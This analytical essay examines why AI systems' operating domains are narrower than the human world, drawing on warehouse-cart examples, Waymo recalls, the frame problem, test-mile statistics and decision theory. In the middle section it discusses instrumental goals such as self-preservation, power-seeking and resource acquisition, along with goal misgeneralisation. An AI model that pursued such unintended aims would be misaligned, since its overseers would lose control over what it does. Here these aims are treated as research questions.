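ODD_S = {(u, c) : u ∈ U, c ∈ C, and (u, c) satisfies R, B and C for system S}

In this definition, c is a context, such as interference of −20 dB, and u is the utility the system provides in that context, such as 15 packets a second. R stands for the requirements, B for the constraints designers had to respect, and C for the range of contexts they built the system to work in. Each power setting covers an area of working points, and these areas can overlap. The ODD of the whole network is the union of these areas. Adaptation moves the network from one area to another but never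 outside the union.

Now suppose the owners want 40 packets a second with interference as bad as −20 dB. The network can deliver only 30 even in the best conditions, and the managing system can adjust only the power settings, none of which would meet the demand. Weyns and Andersson say that a demand like this requires evolution, meaning a change to the design. Engineers might, for example, add a module that lets the devices switch between two radio frequencies. Weyns and Andersson also sketch a system that could find and install such a module by itself, but people would still specify any new goal.

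They argue that every piece of software has an ODD, even if no one has written it down. This includes neural networks, although the boundary of a neural network's ODD may be hard to establish in advance. Their definition fits the sensor network better than it fits a neural network. They describe an ODD both as the conditions for which designers built a system and as the working points at which it meets its requirements. For the sensor network's three power settings, these descriptions give nearly the same domain. They give different domains for a neural network that works well in situations its designers never considered and fails in some that they did, as may happen.

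### What an objective leaves out

The sensor network's goals are defined in terms of packet loss and battery life, and they can't take account of anything that leaves both unchanged. To put this generally, let r stand for the values of all the variables inside a system and e for the value of an excluded factor. If engineers compute the objective J from the represented variables alone, then J(r, e) = f(r) for some function f. For any two values of the excluded factor, e₁ and e₂,

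J(r, e₁) = f(r) = J(r, e₂)

Two worlds that differ only in an excluded factor therefore get the same score, however much the difference matters to people.

Suppose the network has 20 sensors that transmit equally often, and the threshold allows it to lose 10 per cent of all packets. In one building, every sensor loses 5 per cent of its packets. In another, the sensor beside a vaccine refrigerator loses every packet and the other 19 lose none. Total packet loss is 5 per cent in both buildings, so if battery life is also the same, the managing system scores them equally, even though the second network cannot report a refrigerator failure.

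An excluded factor can still affect the score indirectly. If a wet floor makes the warehouse cart hit a shelf, the cart makes fewer deliveries that hour. A cart that learned from its score might learn to drive slowly in an aisle that often floods, even without a variable for water. The equation holds only when the represented variables stay the same over the whole period the score covers. For example, if the cart splashed a worker but lost no time, its score would be the same as if the floor had been dry.

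A system may also represent something that its objective leaves out. The cart's software records battery charge, but its score counts only deliveries. If two routes take the same time and one uses twice as much electricity, the score doesn't favor the more efficient one unless the other would force the cart to stop and recharge. A more accurate battery sensor would not change this. To make the cart save electricity even when doing so doesn't affect deliveries, its designers would have to include electricity use in the score.

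Even when designers include something in the objective, they may measure it badly. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) summarises Pan and colleagues' classification of how a reward, the score used in training, can differ from what designers want. The reward may include the right properties but weight them wrongly, as when the cart's owners deduct too little for a broken box. It may represent the right concept by a different property, as when they count boxes put down instead of boxes delivered to the right bay. Or it may measure the right property over too small a domain, as when they count breakages in the main hall but not in the yard. In the last case, the designers have limited the goal itself to an area that may be smaller than the one where the cart works.

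### Means, subgoals and final goals

People who say that a system "sets its own goals" may mean quite different abilities. The sensor network chooses a means when it raises its power. The cart sets a subgoal, a target that matters only because it helps to reach another one, when it goes to a charging point so that it can carry on delivering. A final goal is one the system pursues for its own sake. The cart's final goal is to make as many deliveries per hour as possible. The cart would change that goal only if it started ranking outcomes by something else, such as the number of boxes that arrive unbroken.

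In *The paradox of autonomy*, an essay from the time of Sony's robot dog AIBO, Riegler argues that the artefacts of his day could choose subgoals but not final goals. Designers decide beforehand that a robotic lawnmower should cut the grass efficiently and that a navigation system should find the shortest route. The machines have only what Riegler calls "subgoal-autonomy", the freedom to find the best chain of subgoals.

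It isn't always obvious which kind of goal a system has changed. Riegler borrows from Powers (1973) the idea of a hierarchy of feedback loops in which each loop sets the target for the loop below it. Suppose a building's energy software resets a thermostat every hour to keep the gas bill under £100 a month. The thermostat's target may drop from 20 °C to 18 °C on a cold day, but the limit on the bill stays the same. Anyone who watched only the thermostat might think the system's main goal had changed, when only a subgoal had.

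One way to test whether a target is a subgoal is to make reaching it useless. Suppose the warehouse staff start replacing the cart's battery every night, so the cart no longer needs to recharge. If it stops visiting the charging point, charging was a subgoal. If it keeps going there and makes fewer deliveries as a result, it may have acquired charging as a final goal, or it may just have outdated information about its battery. Behaviour alone often can't show whether a system has a strange goal or is mistaken about the world.

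### Whether a machine's goals are its designer's

Riegler's description of existing machines suggests a more general argument that a machine's goals always belong to its designers. A machine can revise a target only by applying some criterion, such as deliveries per hour, and it needs another criterion to revise that one. The chain has to end in a criterion that a person wrote or a training process that a person set up. The OECD likewise traces every objective back to a human who started the development.

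Riegler expects engineers to build machines whose goals are completely independent of ours. He starts from the observation that designers care about a machine's output, whereas animals act to control their input. An animal must keep its temperature, water, glucose and similar variables within certain limits to survive, and it drinks or moves away from obstacles to change what it senses. Riegler argues that if a machine worked this way, people's instructions could trigger changes in it but could not determine what those changes would be. He compares living with such machines to domesticating animals, and notes that people have domesticated only 14 of 148 mammals.

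The difference between controlling outputs and controlling inputs can't support this prediction by itself. Riegler's example of a controlled input is a thermostat, whose set point people choose. An animal differs because its limits come from what it needs to survive, and no one chose them. Riegler doesn't explain in detail how engineers would get from lawnmowers and robot dogs to machines with needs of that kind, so his forecast is weaker than his description of the machines he knew.

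A better objection, which applies to machines that already exist, is that the general argument confuses where a goal came from with who chose it. A child's ambitions come partly from the parents' genes and decisions, but that doesn't make them the parents' ambitions. Likewise, people may start the process that gives a machine its goals without choosing those goals.

Fourie uses Aristotle to explain how this can happen. A bed has a purpose only because people make beds and sleep in them. Fourie argues that AI systems are artefacts in the same sense, with ends that people impose through design, training and deployment. Once an end is set, other things become necessary to achieve it, as a house requires bricks and beams. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity. If training rewards long-term planning, and the system then works somewhere with limited resources, it may need to acquire resources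 even though no designer made that a goal. AI researchers call such aims instrumental goals, and include self-preservation and power-seeking among them.

Aims can also arise by accident. Fourie gives Aristotle's example of a man who goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who repays him a debt. In the same way, training data, a user's request and some limit in the computing infrastructure may combine to produce behaviour that nobody intended. Fourie also points out that people impose goals on an AI system at several levels. The developer's training objective, the purposes of the institution that deploys the system and the intentions of its users may conflict. When they do, it is hard to say whose goals the system is supposed to pursue.

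A system that needs resources will try to acquire them only if its training has made it able and disposed to do so. A house needs bricks, but it doesn't follow that the builder will go and get them. Hypothetical necessity therefore doesn't quite establish Fourie's conclusion that instrumental goals are features to manage rather than bugs that engineers can remove. Fourie acknowledges that empirical evidence about instrumental goals is limited. He also suggests that designers could make resource acquisition less necessary by shortening a system's planning horizon, which implies that they have a good deal of control over whether it happens.

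Instrumental goals are also only subgoals, so a system could acquire them while keeping the final goal its designers gave it. Goal misgeneralisation challenges the designer's control more directly. Fourie, drawing on 2022 work by Langosco and colleagues, describes it as a system remaining competent but pursuing a goal other than the training reward. Suppose engineers train the cart in simulated warehouses and reward it for reaching the loading bay, which is always at the north wall. The cart may learn to go either to the bay or to the north wall. If its owners later move the bay to the south wall, a cart that learned the wrong goal will drive north by an efficient route, avoiding every obstacle.

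The reward could not have prevented this, because in every training warehouse a cart that aims for the bay takes the same actions as one that aims for the north wall, and so gets the same score. Like the cart on a wet floor, the engineers have information that fits both possibilities. Which aim the cart learns depends on chance, or on which pattern its learning method picks up more easily. Engineers can separate the two aims by moving the bay during training, but only if it occurs to them that the bay's position might matter.

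The misdirected cart may have a different goal from the one its engineers wanted, or it may have that goal and mistake the north wall for a loading bay. There may be no fact about which description is right, because nobody wrote either a goal or a definition of "bay" into the cart. Either way, the reward the engineers chose produced a cart that doesn't do what they wanted.

Designers therefore control a system's inputs more firmly than its goals, at least when the system learns its behaviour. Training cannot make the cart detect water if none of its sensors responds to it. Engineers have similarly firm control over an objective they write by hand, like the sensor network's. With a trained system, they choose the reward and the training situations, which narrow down the system's aims without fully determining them. The limit on inputs also restricts which aims the system can acquire, because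 it cannot adjust its behaviour to a difference that never affects its inputs. A cart might learn to seek the north wall by accident, but it could not learn to seek dry floors if nothing it sensed ever varied with water.

### Waymo's recalls

If perceiving and pursuing are separate, a system should sometimes detect a hazard correctly and still do the wrong thing. Waymo's recalls are a good place to look for this, because the company has to describe each defect to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo owns all the affected cars, so a recall usually means changing their software or restricting where they drive.

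On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable and kept going at reduced speed. The defect affected 3,791 vehicles, which might slow down but not stop for such water on faster roads. Unlike the warehouse cart, these cars could both sense the hazard and classify it.

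The car may have misjudged the water or given too little weight to the danger. The report leaves the space for the cause blank, and the car's behaviour can't show which it was. Waymo's software may work differently, but suppose a car stops whenever p × L is greater than S, where p is the probability that the water is impassable, L is the harm from driving into impassable water, and S is the harm from stopping on a fast road. If p is 0.2, L is 10 and S is 3, the car keeps going, because 2 is less than 3. Better perception might raise p to 0.4, or engineers might decide that they had underestimated the harm and raise L to 20. Either change brings the product to 4 and makes the car stop.

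On the day of the incident, Waymo first responded by using weather-related controls and map changes to restrict its cars from operating at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May. Its declared operating domain in California allows driving in all rain and has no separate entry for standing water.

A clearer perceptual failure occurred in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars did not recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes these incidents to software that wrongly gave priority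 to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, which leaves unclear whether the fault was in perception, priorities or both.

Waymo changed both its software and its operations. It improved the software's recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. It also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. Making these changes together was a sensible way to fix a dangerous fault quickly, but if incidents had fallen, observers could not have told from the decline alone which change was responsible.

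The clearest fault in priorities led to a recall the previous December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, then drove off too soon. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car waited, its software could classify it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and move it out of the way. The cars had detected the bus and stopped correctly, but the aim of not blocking other vehicles then overrode the need to stay still. Waymo changed the software to prevent this.

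This fault, too, involved both what the cars perceived and what they pursued. The feature for avoiding priority vehicles already existed, but the fault appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software classified the car as being in the way more often, so the cars behaved differently even though the aim that caused the trouble had not changed. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

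Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether Waymo's update had failed to stop its cars from passing school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. These later violations may have a different cause from the earlier ones, so they don't show that Waymo's diagnosis was wrong.

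Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One followed a collision at an intersection where a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. This suggests the car may have treated the instruction as over once it lost sight of the officer. If so, it needed a better memory of signals it could no longer see. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

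The other recall again concerned closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, months after the summer's remedy. They included the Highway 101 incident that helped bring about California's freeway ban. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo had already paused freeway rides once, in May, and gradually resumed them from late July. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Waymo's cars had kept entering active construction zones despite the company's corrections.

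The DMV will keep the ban until Waymo shows that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo must therefore show improvement in both perception and behaviour, whichever was at fault. During its nationwide pause, the company still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It had no permanent remedy for the closed-lane recall in November, so it kept all 4,488 vehicles off freeways as an interim measure.

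Despite these faults, Waymo's overall safety record is strong. Sataua reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, cautioned in Sataua's article that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so miles driven by earlier versions may not show how safe the current one is.

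A crash rate also omits information, much as total packet loss did for the sensor beside the refrigerator. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in the November recall involved a collision, so none would raise Waymo's crash rate. The DMV counted them anyway because construction workers were in the zones that the cars kept entering.

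## Technical reasons the domain is narrower than the human world

Waymo's engineers could work on the faults behind its recalls because they knew about closed lanes, school buses and floods. Many other things stay outside an operating domain because sensors, computers and test programmes cannot cover them. Some of these limits shrink as machines improve, but no machine will remove the ones that follow from arithmetic or logic.

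### Sensor range and noise

A sensor's range limits how fast a vehicle can safely go. If the warehouse cart's obstacle sensor reaches 2 metres and the coefficient of friction on a wet floor is 0.2, the cart can stop within that range only from speeds up to √(2 × 0.2 × 9.8 × 2), or 2.8 metres a second, even if it starts braking as soon as it detects an obstacle. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so doubling the range raises the safe speed by only about 41 per cent.

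Reducing noise, the random error in sensor readings, takes time. Averaging n independent readings divides the typical error by √n, so 100 readings reduce an error of 10 centimetres to 1 centimetre. At 50 readings a second this takes two seconds, during which a cart moving at 2 metres a second travels 4 metres. Averaging does not reduce an error that is the same in every reading, such as one from a crooked mounting.

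Noise can give a system the wrong goal. The thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies systems that must carry out tasks they were not trained on. Such a system works out its task from a small set of recorded situations with scores attached. When noise was added to the readings of a simulated walking robot, the system misjudged its current situation. It also misjudged which situations had earned high scores, so it pursued the wrong task.

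Giving the system a memory of earlier readings helped a great deal. But memory cannot resolve every form of incomplete observation, even in principle, although the thesis claims it can, because no history of readings would give a thermostat the price of gas.

Engineers can keep extending sensors' range and reducing their noise. A longer range won't help the cart detect a person behind a shelf, but a camera on the ceiling might. No set of sensors will ever detect everything, although designers can usually add a sensor for a particular thing once they know they need it.

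### Combinations and memory

Each factor that designers add multiplies the number of situations they have to consider. Thirty yes-or-no factors, such as whether the floor is wet or the tyres are worn, can combine in 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 ways. A team that tested one combination a second would need 34 years, and adding one more factor would double that to 68. A computer that simulated a million combinations a second would finish all the combinations of 30 factors in 18 minutes, but 60 factors would take about 36,500 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more factors in the same time.

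Memory runs out in the same way. Suppose the cart's designers stored the right action for every situation in a table. Dividing a 100-by-50-metre warehouse into 10-centimetre squares gives 500,000 positions. With 100 battery levels and 50 obstacle distances, the table has 2.5 billion entries, which would fit on an ordinary disk. The 30 extra factors would increase it to about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ entries, or 2.7 million terabytes at one byte each.

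Engineers can't eliminate this growth, but they rarely need to test every combination. Some combinations can't occur, and many factors are unrelated. Eight well-chosen tests can cover all four combinations of any two of the 30 factors. They would expose a fault that appears whenever the floor is wet and the tyres are worn, but they might miss one that also requires a heavy load.

Learning systems can use patterns in the world. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) points out that real data occupy only a small, structured part of the space of possible data. For example, almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static, so a program that looks for puddles never has to deal with most possible images. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) says that large neural networks and real-world data both tend towards patterns that a short program could produce, which helps to explain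 why one model can do well on many problems.

The number of combinations is therefore a poor guide to how hard a domain is. But *Why Code, Why Now* also notes that structured data can be computationally hard to learn from, and a system that handles nearly all ordinary cases may still fail on a rare combination.

Making a model bigger is an inefficient way to reduce its remaining errors. If the error falls in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the size of the model or its dataset, halving the error means multiplying N by 2^(1/α). *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) argues that α is below 0.1 for any data that vary in more than about 40 independent ways, so halving the error would require a model or dataset more than 1,000 times as large. The paper concludes that such growth is unsustainable and recommends building physics into models. Its calculation covers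 only size, but developers also improve models through better algorithms and data.

### Gaps in the training data

Suppose something happens on one cart journey in 10,000. The chance that a log of 10,000 journeys contains no example of it is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 per cent. The owners would need a log of about 30,000 journeys to have a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one example.

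A gap in the data can also make a system overconfident. Suppose the cart learns only from a log of old journeys, by estimating the score each action would earn. If no cart in the log took the shortcut through the yard, the estimate for that route could be far too high or too low. The cart picks the action with the highest estimate, so it will tend to pick actions whose scores it has overestimated.

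*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* found this failure in systems trained on small or narrow datasets. The remedy was to train them to give low estimates to actions missing from the data. On small datasets from simulated robots, the best version of this method raised the overall score from 99 to 148, which was still far below what ordinary methods achieve with large and varied data. The remedy deliberately narrows the operating domain by keeping the system close to what the data cover.

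Small domains need much less data. The same thesis describes a controller for heating and ventilation that learned from three hours of experimenting with each simulated building. Compared with a conventional set of rules, it cut emissions by 31 per cent in one building but increased them in the other two.

More data will keep shrinking these gaps. But no log contains things that haven't happened yet, such as a new kind of vehicle or a change in the warehouse's packaging, and simulated data include them only if somebody thinks to add them.

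### The frame problem and the qualification problem

Early AI researchers tried to give machines knowledge by writing facts in formal logic. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, the difficulty of stating in such logic what an action leaves unchanged.

Suppose a program for the cart contains the rule "after the cart picks up box 7, it is holding box 7". This rule doesn't imply that box 8 is still on its shelf or that the door is still open, because logic allows anything the rules don't exclude. With 100 facts that can change, which logicians call fluents, and 20 possible actions, the designers might need almost 2,000 extra statements about what stays the same. They would also find these hard to think of because, as *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) notes, people who describe an action naturally remember only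 its effects.

McCarthy later proposed that a program should assume as few changes as possible. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott produced a counterexample in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a target. The obvious conclusion is that the target dies. But the gun could somehow become unloaded during the wait, so that the target survives, and this would involve no more changes. A program following McCarthy's rule therefore can't choose between the two outcomes.

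Raymond Reiter's solution of 1991 uses one statement for each fluent, which lists every action that can change it. For box 7 the statement might be:

holding box 7 after action a ⇔ a is "pick up box 7", or (holding box 7 before a, and a is not "put down box 7")

The cart's designers now need about 100 statements instead of 2,000. In general, according to *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024), the number of statements now grows with the number of fluents rather than with the number of fluents multiplied by the number of actions. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) calls the solutions to the frame problem elegant and counts them among the field's major milestones.

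Reiter's method keeps good track of the represented domain, but it assumes that the designers have listed every way a fluent can change. If they didn't list bumps as a way for the cart to lose a box, and a bump knocks box 7 off, the program will conclude that the cart is still holding it.

Philosophers use "frame problem" more broadly, for the difficulty of working out which facts are relevant. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) traces this use to Daniel Dennett's thought experiment about a robot and a bomb. The robot has to fetch its spare battery from a room where a bomb is about to go off. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery but fails to work out that this will also bring out the bomb, which is on the same wagon. An improved robot checks the consequences of its plan one by one, including many irrelevant ones, and is still checking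 when the bomb explodes. Faster computers and better search methods reduce this difficulty, but every system still has to leave most consequences unchecked.

The qualification problem is that nobody can list everything that might prevent an action from succeeding. McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. The boat must not leak or be chained to the bank. McCarthy observed that however many requirements people add, anyone can think of another.

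Logicians found a way for a program to act without first ruling out every obstacle. The program can assume that nothing prevents a boat from crossing unless it has information to the contrary, and withdraw the conclusion if it learns that an oar is broken. McCarthy and Reiter each published an exact version of this reasoning in 1980. However, if the program has no term for a leak, it will still conclude that a leaking boat can cross.

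Language models don't depend on such lists, but they can make similar mistakes. In one *ProRAC* (2025) case, a model correctly recorded that a crate was on a pallet but failed to record that the pallet was therefore not clear. Newer models have surpassed those tested in the paper, and a better model can avoid this mistake because the problem contained all the necessary information. A leak that nobody mentions and no sensor detects is harder to deal with because the model has no information about it.

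### How many miles would show that a car is safe

If engineers can't list everything that might go wrong, they can still drive a car for a long time and count what does go wrong. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how long this would take. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Let F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ be the chance of a death in any one mile, and let R = 1 − F be the chance of no death. If the miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without a death is Rⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, n must be so large that a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

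Rⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ −3.00 / (−1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. By the same reasoning, a single death during that driving would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for more demanding questions and for injuries, which are much more common than deaths.

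| What testers want to show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than the human rate, after a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is 20% better than the human rate (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had analysed 271.3 million driverless miles, almost the distance in the first row. But that distance is enough only if nobody dies, and Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Its figures imply about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have had about 58. This is strong evidence that the cars have few serious crashes, and it makes a low death rate likely, but it isn't the test that Kalra and Paddock described.

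The benchmarks differ too. The figure of 1.09 covers all US roads and all motor vehicles, including motorcycles. Waymo's miles come from five urban areas with little or no snow, and its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. Waymo advises against using a national average because crash rates vary so much from place to place.

Waymo's cars and territory also keep changing. In the mailing-list exchange *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini's point that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor how people use it changes. Waymo approves each software release separately. In October, Waymo (2026) announced that a new version of one of its vehicles would soon carry passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas, and Las Vegas was not one of the five areas.

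Suppose that only the latest 20 million miles used the current software. A car as dangerous as the average human driver would have about an 80 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death, and a 91 per cent chance of covering the 8.6 million miles Waymo had driven in Atlanta without one. Excluding all the older miles would be too strict, since a new release probably keeps most of what the previous one did well. But counting them in full would be justified only if no update made the cars worse, and the August 2025 release made them worse at waiting for school buses.

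Larger fleets cover the test miles sooner, but they don't reduce the number of miles needed, which grows as cars get safer. Showing that a car is ten times safer than human drivers would take 2.75 billion miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend adding other evidence, such as simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies. Designers can also keep the operating domain small, so that test miles build up faster in each set of conditions. This gives them a reason to exclude snow even if their cars might handle it well.

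### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton think that an automated system will always face a world far too large for it. Javed presented this "big world hypothesis" at a seminar (Amii, 2023), and he and Sutton published a paper on it in 2024. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* quotes their definition, which is that in many problems the environment is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent can't perceive the whole state of the world or store the best action for every state, so it has to rely on approximations.

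Javed and Sutton argue that bigger computers will not remove this limit, because the world gets more complex along with them. Better sensors produce more detailed data, which are harder to predict. Other people's machines are part of the world, and they also improve. A program can predict a beginner's moves at the board game Go by treating them as almost random, but to predict the moves of AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, it would need a model of AlphaZero's whole strategy.

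In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton concluded that systems must keep learning after deployment so that their approximations suit the part of the world they are in. The interviewer objected that some companies had successfully trained self-driving cars mainly in simulators. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever they differed too much from real roads, and that he would rather have the agent do this for itself. He thus conceded that simulation can work where a domain is valuable enough to pay for the engineers. Javed and Sutton have a commercial interest in the question because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn continually.

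Huh and colleagues (2024) propose a rival view, the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. If so, very large networks might eventually simulate the world well. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* leaves the dispute open but predicts that the world will become "smaller" for machines in the long run. However, agreement between networks is weak evidence that their model is complete, because networks that learn from similar photographs and text could share the same gaps.

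A better objection is that an agent's size may not matter much. A thermostat works even though it is far simpler than the house it heats. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh summarise a theorem by Dong and colleagues (2022) that puts an upper bound on how far a small learning agent can fall short of the best possible agent of unlimited size. The bound depends on the agent's size and the complexity of its environment. A small agent can therefore do well in a simple enough environment, and the research on structure in real data suggests that many environments are simpler than they look. Javed and Sutton claim only that the agent is too small in "many" problems, which allows for such cases.

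In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give the hypothesis a firmer basis. Earlier researchers limited the agent by hand, for example by capping its memory, which Lewandowski and colleagues consider arbitrary. They instead treat the agent as a computation that runs inside a larger one and occupies a finite part of it. They prove that there are always some sequences of inputs and outputs that such an agent cannot produce.

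An agent with finite memory cannot record every fact about a large enough environment. With m bits, it can be in 2^m internal states. If its surroundings contain m + 1 independent yes-or-no facts, they can be arranged in 2^(m+1) ways, so at least two arrangements must leave the agent in the same internal state. An exact model of the environment would also have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself, as MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* explains.

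This limit is permanent, but the missing facts may not matter to anyone. Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent does worse than it could if it stops learning. The proof covers only agents that pursue an objective they call interactivity, which rewards behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past. A thermostat has no such objective and loses nothing by not learning. In their experiments, larger networks of one simple type achieved more interactivity, so extra capacity helped even though it could never remove the limit.

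Limited memory is also rarely the reason a system omits a particular fact. The warehouse cart would need only one more bit to record whether the floor is wet.

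## Methodological reasons the domain is narrower than the human world

Storing that extra bit would take almost no memory, but the cart's designers would first have to decide what "wet" means. A freshly mopped aisle is damp for ten minutes, a burst pipe leaves a centimetre of water, and spilled oil is slippery without being wet. They would also have to decide how big a puddle must be to count, and what the cart should do when it meets one. Until they settle these questions, nobody can program or test the feature.

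Designers would narrow a system's domain even if they had unlimited sensors, memory and computing power, because a narrower domain makes the system possible to test and analyse. To test a system, engineers need a set of situations and a rule for telling success from failure in each. To prove something about it, they also need to describe those situations mathematically. A requirement such as "Carry boxes without causing trouble" is too vague for testing or proof. Engineers could instead use "Stop within 1.1 metres from 2 metres a second on any film of water less than 2 millimetres deep", but that requirement does not cover a film of oil.

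### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage faced the same need for boundaries in his theory of rational choice, *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In this theory, a person lists the possible states of the world and the outcome of each available act in each state. The person gives every state s a probability p(s) and every outcome a utility u, a number for how desirable it is, and then picks the act a with the highest expected utility:

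EU(a) = the sum, over all states s, of p(s) × u(a, s)

In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. These three acts and the egg's two possible states give a table of six outcomes, and for the purposes of the decision that table is the whole world. It leaves out who is coming to dinner and whether the shop is still open.

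Savage called a simplified problem of this kind a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* recounts that he explained the idea with two proverbs. In a small world you can always "look before you leap", while in a large one you can cross some bridges only when you come to them. Binmore (2017) writes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, but that modern Bayesians proceed as if it were always the rational way to choose.

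Savage's theory cannot select the small world, because it can be applied only after the states have been listed. Savage admitted that he could not formulate criteria for selecting it and believed the choice was a matter of judgement and experience. He added that people have plenty of practice at making it and usually agree.

But judgement can go wrong, and a more detailed description may then reverse the decision. Suppose the cart's software has to choose between a short route and a long one. The short route takes 60 seconds when it is clear, which is 90 per cent of the time, and 160 seconds when it is blocked. The long route always takes 80 seconds.

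Short route: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 160 = 70 seconds

The software picks the short route. Now the designers split each state into "dry" and "wet". The short aisle is wet 5 per cent of the time, whether or not it is blocked, and a cart that enters it when it is wet skids into a shelf and loses another 600 seconds.

Short route: 70 + 0.05 × 600 = 100 seconds

The long route is now better. But if the designers split "wet" again, they may find that carts skid only on puddles that nobody has mopped, which account for one wet floor in five. The average for the short route then falls to 70 + 0.01 × 600 = 76 seconds, making it the better route again. Only the description of the warehouse differs between the three calculations.

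The designers could have avoided this by timing real trips over a whole year. Their averages, including skids, would have been 66 and 166 seconds, and the overall figure would have been 76 seconds however finely they divided the states. Instead they assumed a dry floor, probably without noticing. A small world gives the right decision if the values in its table match the averages from a more detailed table. To check this from the description alone, designers would have to work out that detailed table, which is the work the small world was supposed to save.

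### SHRDLU and the micro-worlds

In the early 1970s, some AI researchers deliberately built small worlds, which Minsky and Papert (1971) called "micro-worlds" in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*. Each was a "fairyland" so simplified that almost every statement about it would be false of the real world.

Minsky and Papert took the idea of micro-worlds from the way engineers think. An engineer who studies a vibrating machine may start by assuming perfectly rigid parts and no friction. The equations then predict infinite resistance at some frequency. The engineer recognises this absurd result as a sign of resonance and builds a second model, with damping, to study that frequency. The engineer knows where each model fails as well as what it predicts. Minsky and Papert wanted programs to have several micro-worlds, and hoped eventually to learn how to "knit them together".

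The best-known micro-world belonged to SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The user typed English sentences to a simulated robot arm, which moved coloured blocks and pyramids around a table on a television screen. Winograd explains in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* that he wanted to study how grammar, meaning and reasoning work together. He could not give a program everything a person knows, so he chose "a tiny bit of the world" and gave the program deep knowledge of it.

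SHRDLU did very well inside this domain. When the user asked for a block taller than the one it was holding, it identified the right one. When the user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, it built one. It could also correct a user who said there had been five blocks to the left of the box when there had been four. It could do all this because Winograd had given it complete information about where everything was, which he could do because he had invented everything in the scene.

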